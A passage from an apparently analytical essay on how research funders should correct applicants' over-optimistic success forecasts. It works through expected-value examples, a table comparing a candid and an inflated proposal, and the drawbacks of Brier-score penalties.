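Applying the same discount to every forecast can improve a funder's budget but can't help the funder choose between proposals. Suppose 50 applicants each put their chance of success at 60%. The correction for primary results lowers this to about 44%, so the funder should expect 22 successes instead of 30. This helps the funder decide how many follow-up projects to budget for, and a company like Sandoz could use its forecasts the same way. But if one applicant says 70% and another says 60%, the first will still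 rank higher after the correction. As with shrinkage, the order can change only if the funder corrects some applicants more than others.

A correction may also not change whether a project deserves money, because a large enough payoff can justify a small chance of success, as with donations to MIRI. An agenda that costs £10 million and would be worth £400 million if it succeeded is a good investment at a 5% chance of success, since its expected value is £20 million. Cutting an applicant's forecast from 60% to 5% would therefore not change the decision, but cutting it to 2% would, because the expected value would fall to £8 million.

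With long shots like this, the difference between a 5% and a 2% chance of success matters much more than the difference between 60% and 50%, but it is very hard to check. If a funder backs 20 independent agendas, all of them will fail about 36% of the time if each has a 5% chance, and about 67% of the time if each has a 2% chance. Twenty failures would therefore be only weak evidence that the funder had overestimated the agendas' chances.

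The value of success may be more uncertain than its probability, and the applicant usually estimates both. An applicant who can't credibly claim a 60% chance of success can claim an enormous payoff instead, and the Treasury has no standard correction for inflated payoffs. Estimates of value can also be too low. Li, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that novel drug candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs, but that companies place relatively little value on this learning and so are reluctant to develop novel drugs. A public funder can reasonably count what other researchers will learn from an agenda, even if it fails.

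### One candid proposal and one inflated proposal

Heavy discounting can do more harm than no discounting if applicants differ in honesty. Suppose two teams each ask for £1 million for a project that would be worth £4 million if it succeeded. Each project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 25%. The first team has a 40% chance and reports it accurately, while the second has a 20% chance but claims 60%.

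| Funder's method | Candid team | Inflated team | Funds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe both | 40% | 60% | Both | £0.4 million |
| Halve both | 20% | 30% | Inflated team only | −£0.2 million |
| Correct each by its own record | 40% | 20% | Candid team only | £0.6 million |

On average, the candid project is worth £0.6 million more than it costs, while the other loses £0.2 million. A funder who halves both forecasts rejects the candid project and funds the other. The candid team will probably notice, and next time it will say 80%. If enough teams do this, forecasts will become more inflated on average, and a funder who bases the discount on that average will discount them even more heavily.

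To make the right choice, the funder has to correct the two teams' forecasts differently. If the second team's earlier forecasts were three times too high and the first team's were accurate, dividing only the second team's forecast by three gives the true probabilities. This requires a record of each team's past forecasts, which most applicants don't have. For newcomers, a funder can start from a base rate and adjust it only as far as the evidence in the proposal justifies, so that stating a higher number doesn't help them.

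Fining teams for inaccurate forecasts would be a poor substitute. Suppose the funder deducts a penalty proportional to a team's Brier score from its later grants. The second team's inflated forecast has an expected score of 0.32. If that team values the £1 million grant at its full amount and can win it only by exaggerating, the penalty would have to exceed about £3.1 million per point to deter it. The candid team would then lose £750,000 on average, because even an honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24.

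A funder could instead ask for a second forecast after awarding the grant and promise that it won't affect the money already agreed. The trial investigators and conference authors were too optimistic even when nothing depended on their answers, so these forecasts would still need correcting. But researchers would have less reason to exaggerate, and the funder would start building the records of individual researchers' forecasts that it needs to correct them fairly.
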